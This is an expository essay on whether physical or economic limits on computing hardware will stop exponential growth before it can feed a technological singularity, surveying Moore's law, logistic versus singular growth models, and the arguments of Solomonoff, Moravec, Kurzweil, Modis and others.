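# Whether computing hardware will plateau before it can drive a technological singularity

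## The argument and the terms it uses

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, advances so fast that human life afterwards bears little resemblance to human life before. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* cites an early example from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating progress. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. Some later forecasts relied mainly on progress in computing hardware. Processors had improved at a roughly constant percentage rate for decades, and the forecasters reasoned that if this continued,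 computers would pass the human brain in raw capacity and then help to design their own faster successors.

A long-standing objection is that hardware cannot keep improving for long enough. In full it has four premises:

1. The case for a singularity rests on exponential improvements in hardware that feed back on themselves.
2. Every such exponential has a ceiling.
3. The ceilings, physical or economic, are near.
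4. Hardware reaches them before the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress.

The argument needs all four premises to hold. Premise 2 is the easiest to accept but supports the conclusion least on its own, since a ceiling may exist and still be a million times above what today's machines can do. Even a near ceiling can come too late. If the feedback takes hold in five years, a limit that hardware reaches in ten may cap the acceleration but cannot prevent it. Premise 1 can also fail, because better software on the same machines might drive the feedback instead.

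According to Sandberg, Theodore Modis was already describing technological growth as an S-curve in 2002. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, treated the singularity as exponential growth followed to its logical conclusion, and rejected it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, expects self-improving AI to run into finite resources and the laws of physics, as chipmaking has. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes nearly the whole argument: bacteria grow exponentially until they hit the side of the dish, chips are close to their limits, and AI will therefore level off at roughly the level of human knowledge. Its author concedes that the existence of a limit settles little and that what matters is when the curve flattens. One reader replied that he also expected it to flatten, but far above human level,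 so he accepts premise 2 and the disagreement is over the other premises.

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that part of the plateau has already happened. He writes that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, peaked in performance per cost around 2018, and that later gains came from one-off features. In December 2025, he estimated that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. Dan Fu of Together AI, a company that sells AI computing, disagrees. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) argues that developers leave much of the capacity of existing chips unused.

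### Chips and Moore's law

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wiring between them. A transistor is a switch with no moving parts, in which a voltage on one terminal allows or blocks a current between two others. A handful of transistors can combine two bits, and thousands can multiply two numbers. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second, so a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

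Moore's law began as an answer to the question of how many components a manufacturer should put on one circuit. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also raises the share of circuits that fail, so the cost per component falls and then rises. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he extrapolated from five data points.

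In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. Intel's *Press Kit* gives this later version, in which transistors per chip double every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The count has closely followed this rate. Thorstad gives 3,500 transistors for the best circuits of 1972 and 114 billion for those of 2022, or about 25 doublings in 50 years.

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip and, in its original form, their price. It is an observation about an industry, not a law of physics. It also doesn't describe speed, and WikiChip lists performance and clock frequency among the common misreadings. In 1965 Moore mentioned speed only as a side benefit, since smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.

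### What can stop and what can go on

Six quantities often pass under the name of "computing power":

- Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second.
- Transistor density is the number of transistors on a given area of chip.
- Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, or FLOP/J. It decides how much computing a data centre can do with the electricity it has.
- Computation per dollar is how much computing a given sum buys. It depends on the price of the chip, its working life and its power bill as well as on its speed.
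- Total computation is all the FLOP that go into something, such as the training of one AI model. A rich enough buyer can raise it without any improvement in chips.
- Effective compute is total computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new algorithm does the same job in half the operations, effective compute doubles on the same machines.

Measures of hardware progress have already diverged. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 magazine article, reports that clock speeds had been flat since 2004 and the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, while density was still growing exponentially and the peak FLOP/s of GPUs was doubling roughly every two years. Someone who declares Moore's law dead may therefore be right about cost per transistor but wrong about density.

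Total computation grew much faster than peak processor speed. The same article cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computation behind the largest AI models rose about a hundred-millionfold, or 27 doublings, between 2012 and 2023. In Asterisk's formula, the computation in a training run is the product of the training time, the number of processors, their peak FLOP/s and the share of the time they spend calculating. Peak speed, at one doubling every two years, accounts for five or six of the 27 doublings. Most of the rise must have come from the other terms, chiefly from more chips running for longer.

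None of the six is a measure of intelligence, a gap Thorstad emphasizes. He notes that transistor counts rose 33 million-fold, but finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He adds that in chess and Go, exponentially more computation has produced only linear gains in rating. The chess example is weaker than it looks, because whether gains are linear or exponential depends on the scale used. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

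### Growth rates add when factors multiply

Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates. This is because the logarithm of X × Y is log X + log Y, and a steady percentage growth rate is a steady rise in the logarithm. The rates are easiest to add when expressed in doublings per year.

Suppose a company's chip count doubles every year, while the FLOP/s of each chip and the efficiency of its software each double every two years. The rates are 1, ½ and ½ doublings a year, so effective compute doubles twice a year, which is a fourfold increase. If the chips stopped improving, effective compute would still be far from a plateau, growing by 1½ doublings a year, or about 2.8-fold. After four years, it would be 64 times its starting level instead of 256 times.

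The example is optimistic in treating the factors as independent. If the company could afford twice as many chips each year only because each chip gave more for the money, or if its software researchers needed ever larger experiments, a halt in chip improvement would lower the other two rates too. The total would still be the sum of the three rates, but each rate would be smaller.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in components per chip into three factors. The number of components had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning less wasted space and more compact components. This largest factor was nearly exhausted, because the newest memory chips were already close to the tightest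 packing possible, and he expected it to contribute only another factor of four. He saw no such limit nearby for the other two factors. He concluded that doubling would slow from every year to about every two years by the end of the decade.

The addition rule gives nearly the same answer. A factor of 640 over sixteen years is 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. The most important source of progress reached its limit, but growth remained exponential at a slower rate.

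### Four kinds of growth

Let A be the quantity that grows and dA/dt the speed at which it does so.

Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, with k constant, so A grows by the same percentage every year. A quantity that doubles every two years increases about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty. At 2 percent a year, Thorstad calculates, the first thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. An exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. Moore's law alone would therefore not produce a singularity, even if it never ended. At most, it could carry hardware to a level at which some other process takes over and increases the growth rate itself.

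Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest equation for it is dA/dt = kA², though any power of A above 1 also produces singular growth. If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, the first doubling takes five years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so A reaches infinity at ten years. It is 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 and 1,000 after 9.99. Thorstad recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model of this type in 1960 in which world population became infinite by 2026. UN projections from 2019 have it levelling off at about 11 billion.

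Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. This includes singular growth as well as milder cases. Ord gives the equation dA/dt = A log A, a form that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred because it avoids the infinity. In this equation, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every ten years, A is 4 after ten years, 16 after twenty, 256 after thirty and 65,536 after forty. A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite on every date. A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that a singularity lies ahead. For example, a quantity that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on never becomes infinite.

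Logistic growth, the S-curve, follows dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is small the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is almost exponential. As A approaches K the bracket shrinks to nothing and growth stops. Suppose A starts at 1, doubles every two years at first and has a ceiling of 1,000:

| Years | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 |
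| 30 | 32,768 | 970 |

After ten years, nobody with noisy data could tell exponential growth from growth that will level off at a ceiling, so a clean exponential record is poor evidence of whether the ceiling is near or far. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a million, delays the bend in the curve by only twenty years.

### Two senses of "singularity"

A limit can stop super-exponential growth just as it can stop exponential growth. The curve then steepens for a time before flattening, without ever becoming vertical. Whether this refutes a forecast depends on what the forecaster meant by "singularity".

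A mathematical singularity is the date at which a model's curve goes to infinity. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes this will really happen. Sandberg, who lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", finds few if any people who think infinite progress is plausible. He complains that the word has led critics to dismiss the whole idea as unphysical. Most forecasters mean a singularity-like acceleration, a finite episode in which feedback compresses years of technical progress into months or less. Ord points out that a model with an infinity in it can describe such an episode well. The model may fit for only a short time, but because growth is so fast, it may cover many orders of magnitude before it breaks down.

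In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with figures that Thorstad quotes, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Physical limits surely rule out the growth predicted for the last three days, but the forecast doesn't depend on it, because a thousandfold gain is already about what its defenders claim. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, also in Thorstad's survey, set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. A hardware ceiling would defeat a claim of that size only if it kept machines below that range or stopped hardware progress before the feedback began.

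## How faster computers could speed up their own improvement

Since Moore's law alone can't produce a singularity, premise 1 depends on a feedback loop in which faster computers shorten the time it takes to make even faster ones. This would happen most simply if computers did the work of the engineers who design them.

Suppose the engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and someone then writes a program that does their whole job at the same pace. The program spends two years designing a machine twice as fast and moves onto that machine. Two years' worth of thinking now takes one year, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

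2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the time left until year four, so the sum never passes four, and infinitely many doublings fit before that year.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 times |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 32 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The four-year figure applies if the program speeds up only when a new machine is finished. If it could use every small improvement as soon as it was made, its speed would follow the equation for singular growth, dA/dt = kA², with k = (ln 2)/2 per year. The speed would then become infinite after 1/k, or 2.9 years.

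Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for his warnings about AI, posted this argument in November 1996 to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts. His post, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (Yudkowsky, 1996), put the point of infinite speed four years after the computers doing the research "reach human equivalence". He was answering Robin Hanson, now an economist, who had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky said his argument needed no extra intelligence, only "recursive Moore's Law". Hanson's objection still applies, because the argument assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same two years of thinking. If each doubling required twice as much thinking as the last, the extra work would cancel out the extra speed, and each would still take two years.

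Yudkowsky (1996), *Nanotechnology*, forecasts that computing speed will become infinite in about 2025. It puts the brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12. If speed doubles every eighteen months, closing that gap takes almost 17 doublings, or 25 years. Computers then speed up their own improvement, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes eighteen months, so the whole series takes three years. Most of the forecast period therefore depends on ordinary Moore's law. Hardware has to improve 100,000-fold without any help from this feedback, and a plateau before then would stop the feedback from starting.

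Leitl (1996) raised the plateau objection two days after the first post, writing under the same subject line, "We're in the saturation zone already." He complained that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, was hardly rising. He expected a jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a halt at the limits of photolithography, the optical process that prints circuits on silicon, and then a wait for nanotechnology. His claim of saturation was decades too early for transistor counts. Yudkowsky had doubts too, and called his own arguments "totally implausible" in the *Nanotechnology* post. He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria does not outweigh the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria can't think.

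### Faster is not the same as smarter

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this mechanism a "speed explosion", in which the designers think faster but no better. He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which they think better, possibly at an unchanged speed. Chalmers argues that either could happen without the other, but that they would work particularly well together.

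In his example, a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If this could go on forever, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations, the machine would be about 1,000 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Without the gains in speed, each generation would take two years, and intelligence would grow at an ordinary exponential rate of about 5 percent a year. The growth becomes infinite in a finite time because the generations get shorter, as Ord proves for feedback loops in general.

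In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considered how a pure speed-up would look from inside and outside the machine. If a society of programs and its whole virtual environment moved to faster hardware, the inhabitants would not notice, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. They could detect the change only by looking out at the physical world, which would seem to have slowed down.

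In the halving series, the programs experience every doubling as two years of work. Ten doublings take them twenty years, so in their time growth is exponential, as in Moore's law. For people outside, the same ten doublings take just under four years, and growth in calendar time is singular, meaning that computer speed approaches infinity at a finite date.

Hardware designers running on faster computers would still have to wait for factories, which would not speed up with them. To designers running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month production run would seem to last 250 years.

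### Solomonoff's equations

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and Ord credits him with the halving series. The mathematics in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) is slightly different, because cheaper computing increases the number of artificial researchers and there is no separate term for how fast each one thinks. The two versions agree only if a thousand researchers can do in one year what one researcher does in a thousand years.

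The model has five symbols:

- t is the time in years from the starting point.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It equals 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community.
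- A is the strength with which research improves hardware.

The community grows as fast as money buys new members:

dc/dt = Rx

The percentage growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff set A from the trend he saw in 1985, when the cost of computing was halving every four years. With c held at 1, ln x rises by A each year and by ln 2 every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Once the machines match the human community, c is 2 and the halving time falls to two years.

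To combine the equations, note that d(ln x)/dt is the same as (1/x)(dx/dt), so the hardware equation can also take the form dx/dt = Acx. Dividing this by dc/dt = Rx cancels x and leaves

dx/dc = Ac/R

Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

Putting this value of x back into dc/dt = Rx gives Solomonoff's result:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes the growth singular, meaning that c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. A larger community improves hardware faster, and better hardware makes the next members of the community cheaper. Solomonoff gave 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Direct integration gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, perhaps because Solomonoff computed the growth in coarse steps. His argument does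 not depend on the difference.

The dates are surprisingly insensitive to money. Cutting the spending to a hundredth delays the infinity less than fivefold, because the human community keeps improving the hardware in the meantime. They are much more sensitive to whether the hardware can keep improving at all. For R = 0.1, the equations give this course:

| Years from start | Community (c) | Computing per dollar (x) |
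|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 |

Between the last two rows, computing per dollar improves a hundredfold in about a year, which would have taken 27 years at the old rate. This acceleration resembles a singularity well before anything becomes infinite, but it requires a technology that can still improve by a factor of several thousand when the feedback begins.

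Solomonoff's own forecast required more hardware improvement than that, because it started the process forty years in the future. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so matching the computer science community, which he put at roughly 10,000 people, would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then correspond to R = 0.1 and put the infinity in about 2036. He called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a community at least 100 times its original size. By his equations, reaching that size would require computing per dollar to improve almost nine-million-fold from its 1985 level.

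He didn't claim to know that it could. He warned that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid, and he identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. It had held so far only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming for "several more orders of magnitude". Beyond that, he had only faith based on past performance. If x did stop rising, the growth rate dc/dt = Rx would become constant, and the community would grow by the same number of researchers every year.

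In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that hardware equivalent to a human brain might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed. But he thought the machine needed to match the whole research community might be smaller by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words. He therefore expected a machine n times larger to do far more than n times the research. Most later models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output.

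### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) leaves money out of the model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He uses two quantities, W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed and memory of its computers. He links them by V = exp(W), so each equal addition to knowledge multiplies V by the same factor. He reasons that independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, an algorithm that halves the work, a processor layout that gets twice the computing from the same number of logic gates, and a circuit technology that fits twice as many gates into the same space together give an eightfold improvement.

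The outcome then depends on who produces the knowledge. If a constant number of people work unaided, dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V. Since V = exp(W), this gives dV/dt = V². The solution is V = −1/t, where t starts negative and V becomes infinite as t reaches 0.

Moravec thought it most realistic to assume that people keep working while computers gradually overtake them. This gives dW/dt = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). The curve follows ordinary Moore's law for a long time before growth accelerates. Suppose people working alone would double V every two years. Ten years before V becomes infinite, computers contribute only 1/31 as much to research as people do, and hardware improves about 3 percent faster than it would without them. Their contribution equals that of people only two years before V becomes infinite.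 A long record of steady exponential growth would therefore appear with or without this feedback.

Moravec considered V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge also takes computation. So he weakened the assumption to see when the singularity would disappear. It remained when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root, or even its fourth root. It disappeared only when V was proportional to W, which gives exponential growth. It returned with V = W², which would hold if knowledge proportionally increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

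He found a cleaner statement four years later. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that large values of n bring it close to 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n

The solution becomes infinite at t = n, where n is 1 for an exponent of 2, 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and 100 for an exponent of 1.01. Bringing the exponent closer to 1 therefore delays the singularity but does not prevent it.

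### Kurzweil's alternative

Moravec discussed these equations with Ray Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil didn't believe in the infinity. According to Sandberg, he saw no good theoretical reason for knowledge to grow at a rate proportional to itself raised to a power greater than 1. Ord adds that Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. This is why Kurzweil preferred growth proportional to x log x.

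Kurzweil justified the formula by analogy with the Internet, whose value to each user, he argued, rises with the logarithm of the number of users. With x users, the total value is therefore x log x. As an argument about research, this is only suggestive. Ord's version is more relevant because it is about researchers. If each AI researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the number of colleagues, total research grows as the number of researchers times that logarithm.

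Kurzweil's earlier model, from 2001, avoided the infinity in another way. Technology and knowledge reinforced each other, producing exponential growth, and the resources devoted to computing also grew exponentially, so knowledge grew doubly exponentially. Sandberg asks why those resources should grow at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge also made the economy richer, and that wealth paid for more computers, the model would have a singularity.

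Moravec's 2003 note confirms that a small change to the growth equation can determine whether it produces a singularity. The solution to dx/dt = x(1 + log x) is exp(exp(t) − 1), which never becomes infinite. Squaring the bracketed term makes x infinite in finite time.

For a forecast about real hardware, however, the speed of growth over a finite range matters more than the infinity. The table follows a quantity that starts out doubling every two years, the rate of Moore's law, until it has increased a millionfold.

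| Growth proportional to | Infinite after | Millionfold after | Growth rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | never | 40 years | unchanged |
| x^1.01 | 289 years | 37 years | 1.15 times the initial rate |
| x^1.1 | 29 years | 22 years | 4 times |
| x(1 + log x) | never | 8 years | 15 times |
| x² | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 1 million times |

Any exponent above 1 leads to a singularity, but this matters little in practice unless the exponent is well above 1. With an exponent of 1.01, growth over the first millionfold increase would be indistinguishable from Moore's law. Growth of Kurzweil's kind never becomes infinite, yet it reaches a millionfold increase in about a third of the time needed with an exponent of 1.1. A ceiling a million times above the starting point would therefore leave room for a sharp acceleration on some of these curves and almost none on others.

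### What the equations assume

All these models leave out things that could weaken the feedback. First, they assume that each doubling of hardware takes a constant amount of research. This assumption appears as the two years of thinking in the halving series, the constant A in Solomonoff's model, and the rule in Moravec's that equal additions to knowledge multiply speed by equal factors. Moravec's weaker versions show that the feedback can survive relaxing this assumption somewhat. But Ord points out that Moore's law has required increasing amounts of labour and capital, and whether automated research would accelerate depends on how quickly those requirements rise.

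The models are also based on the assumption that only thinking takes time. In the halving series, designers have two minutes to invent, build and install the machine that completes the twentieth doubling. If fabrication took three months regardless of who designed the chip, the time per doubling could never drop below three months. Hardware would still improve sixteenfold a year, much faster than usual, but the growth would be exponential rather than singular.

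History gives another reason not to equate the pace of research with thinking speed. One contributor to an online debate about Vinge's ideas, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the "cycle speed" of human brains. This suggests that progress can accelerate without faster brains, so it might also accelerate without faster chips, but it doesn't show how much faster brains would add.

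Even if thinking were all that mattered, faster hardware might not produce proportionally better thinking. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years on the steady trend in hardware. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) considered how the singularity might fail to happen. He suggested that the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that software would remain too poor to support radical hardware research.

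Under Vinge's logarithmic rule, research in Moravec's equations would advance at the rate log V instead of V, where V is computing speed. If speed is exponential in knowledge, so that V = exp(W), then log V is just W and dW/dt = W. Knowledge then grows exponentially and speed grows doubly exponentially, which is the kind of growth Kurzweil describes. If V is only proportional to W, knowledge grows at the rate log W, which is much slower than exponential growth and involves almost no acceleration. Neither case therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, but the acceleration mostly disappears only if hardware research also has strongly diminishing returns.

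Finally, none of the equations includes an upper limit. Chalmers accepts that physics must impose one, which rules out his infinitely many generations. But he argues that human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near that limit, so machines might go far beyond human speed and intelligence in a short time before reaching it. He thinks the biggest obstacle to human-level AI is finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when it will arrive. He also notes that Yudkowsky had by then marked the essay containing the halving series as obsolete and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

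## Whether every exponential trend ends in a plateau

None of the equations for a speed explosion contains an upper limit, but according to premise 2, every real exponential trend has one. Premise 2 is hard to deny for a single physical quantity. For example, a chip contains a finite number of atoms, so the number of transistors on it cannot double forever. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the stronger claim that the limit is only about ten times the level at which growth begins to seem explosive.

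### Modis and the "knee" of the curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) uses the logistic equation to argue that apparently exponential growth is always the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply faster as their number rises, until the grass runs short. Modis sees the same pattern in epidemics, rumours and the sales of new products. The field sets the limit for rabbits, but it is much less clear what sets the limit for a technology or whether engineers can raise it. The analogy is therefore better evidence that a limit exists than of how high it is.

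Modis bases his estimate of the ceiling's height on what Kurzweil called the "knee", the point where an exponential seems to turn sharply upward. Modis points out that a true exponential has no knee. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary graph the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes. He therefore gives a range for the knee's position. He argues that it can come no later than the moment when the S-curve clearly departs from the exponential, which he takes to be a gap of 15 percent. The quantity has then reached 13 percent of its ceiling and can still grow about sevenfold. He also argues that the knee cannot come much before 10 percent of the ceiling, because a process smaller than that, which he compares to a seedling that a rabbit can still eat, has no serious effect on society.

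The sevenfold figure follows from the choice of 15 percent. Let p be the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. The exponential then exceeds the S-curve by d = p/(1 − p), and rearranging this gives the factor by which the quantity can still grow:

1/p = 1 + 1/d

For d = 15 percent, the factor is 7.7. If Modis had counted a gap of 5 percent as clear, the factor would be 21, and for 1 percent it would be 101. The calculation uses no facts about any technology, so to apply it to computers, he needs separate evidence that their growth has already departed from the exponential by d.

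His historical examples don't supply this evidence. He puts the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses, and finds that cumulative production was then 7 percent of its ceiling. He had almost eighty more years of oil data to fit, but for transistors he relied on Moore's expectation of three more generations. Three doublings are a factor of eight, which puts the present at 12.5 percent of the ceiling. He also constrained his fitted curve to level off by the late 2020s. He therefore assumed a nearby ceiling, and the fit could not test that assumption.

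### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

On a logistic curve, the growth rate is k(1 − p), where p is the share of the ceiling reached, so the rate falls linearly as p rises. The table shows this for a quantity that initially doubles every two years.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate | Gap between exponential and S-curve | Growth still possible |
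|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 2.02 years | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 95% | 2.1 years | 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 87% | 2.3 years | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 100% | 2-fold |

At 1 percent of the ceiling, a doubling takes about a week longer than at the start, too small a change to detect in any real record of chip prices or speeds. If a researcher measures the growth rate at 95 percent of its early value, give or take 5 percentage points, the quantity could be at 10 percent of its ceiling or at almost none of it, so the growth still possible could be anything from tenfold to unlimited. The warning is also short, because the curve takes about seven years to climb from 1 to 10 percent of the ceiling and only six more to reach 50 percent, where the growth rate has halved.

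In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data. They varied the errors in the data and how much of the curve the data covered, then tabulated the uncertainty in the fitted ceiling, slope and midpoint. Their rule of thumb assumes data that cover at least half of the S-curve, with errors below 10 percent. Someone asking whether a still-steady exponential is about to bend has data for much less than half of the curve.

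Modis's own work on world population shows how much the ceiling of a fitted S-curve depends on the period chosen. His curve for 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion people. His curve for the past two thousand years levels off at 1,750 billion in 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent. He also describes this longer curve as 23 percent complete, which would put its ceiling near 26 billion, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Either figure is far higher than the ceiling from the shorter period.

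In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) forecast a plateau in AI capabilities in the near future. It fitted an S-curve to results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The curve's inflection point for the underlying models fell just after September 2024. The curve matched the existing data better than METR's exponential did, although its extra parameters made that easier. METR's chart of its results then continued until May 2026 and ended with the model Claude Mythos, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of that model at least 16 hours, whereas METR's January table had given Claude Opus 4.5 a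 little over five. This is evidence against a plateau at the January level, but it doesn't show where a higher one might lie, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

Growth can also stop with much less warning than a logistic curve gives, as it did when clock speed stalled in the early 2000s.

### How Modis's forecasts turned out

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) estimated that he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves in 22 years. His best result in the 2012 chapter concerns AIDS deaths in the United States. He fitted a curve to data up to 1988, when some forecasters expected a catastrophe, and the curve levelled off in the 1990s at 2.3 percent of all deaths. Later data stayed close to the curve until about 1995, after which the share fell as treatment improved.

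His forecast for energy did worse. A graph from 1988 showed natural gas gradually replacing oil while coal declined. Twenty years later, coal's share of the market was much larger than the graph predicted, and gas's share was smaller. Modis interprets the gap as pressure building up in the energy system, which environmentalists express. But if a departure from the curve counts as pressure to return to it, hardly any data could show that the curve is wrong.

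Thorstad's transistor counts allow a rough test of Modis's forecast for Moore's law. If the number of transistors on a chip had doubled every two years from 3,500 in 1972, it would have reached 3.7 billion in 2012. Modis expected at most an eightfold increase from there, to about 29 billion, but the best circuits of 2022 had 114 billion. He had fitted his forecast to Intel's processors, and the 2022 figure is for an Apple processor that joins two pieces of silicon, but even half that figure is about twice his ceiling.

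He also tried to detect saturation from the time between new versions of a product. In his theory, these intervals lengthen until the midpoint of a larger S-curve and then shorten. Windows XP had gone the longest without a successor. Vista went only 57 percent as long, and Windows 7 would go 53 percent as long if Windows 8 appeared in 2012. He inferred that the technology of Windows would by then be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted. But Windows 10 later went longer than XP without a successor, more than six years from 2015 to 2021.

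An exponential curve did even worse on his broadest data set, a list of milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. It predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change by about 2023. His logistic curve predicts the next milestone in 2033, so it can't be tested until then, and the result will depend on what people agree to call a milestone.

He forecast a ceiling of 33 percent of the population for Internet use outside the United States and the European Union, but expected growth to resume after about a decade, once infrastructure, education and living standards had improved. Such a ceiling is compatible with long-run exponential growth if another S-curve follows soon enough.

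### One technology after another

Kurzweil made this point about computing in a reply printed with Modis's chapter. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but his "law of accelerating returns" says that basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per constant dollar, grow exponentially across successive technologies. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until that approach stopped working, then moved to transistors and later to integrated circuits. Kurzweil counts five technologies, including the earlier electromechanical and relay machines, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. His graph rises by 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000, which is a doubling about every two years. The version in his reply ends in 2008.

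He considers most of Modis's examples irrelevant. Car accidents and AIDS are not information technologies, and the number of Internet users obviously has to level off. He also rejects the transistor count as a basic measure, because it describes progress within a single technology.

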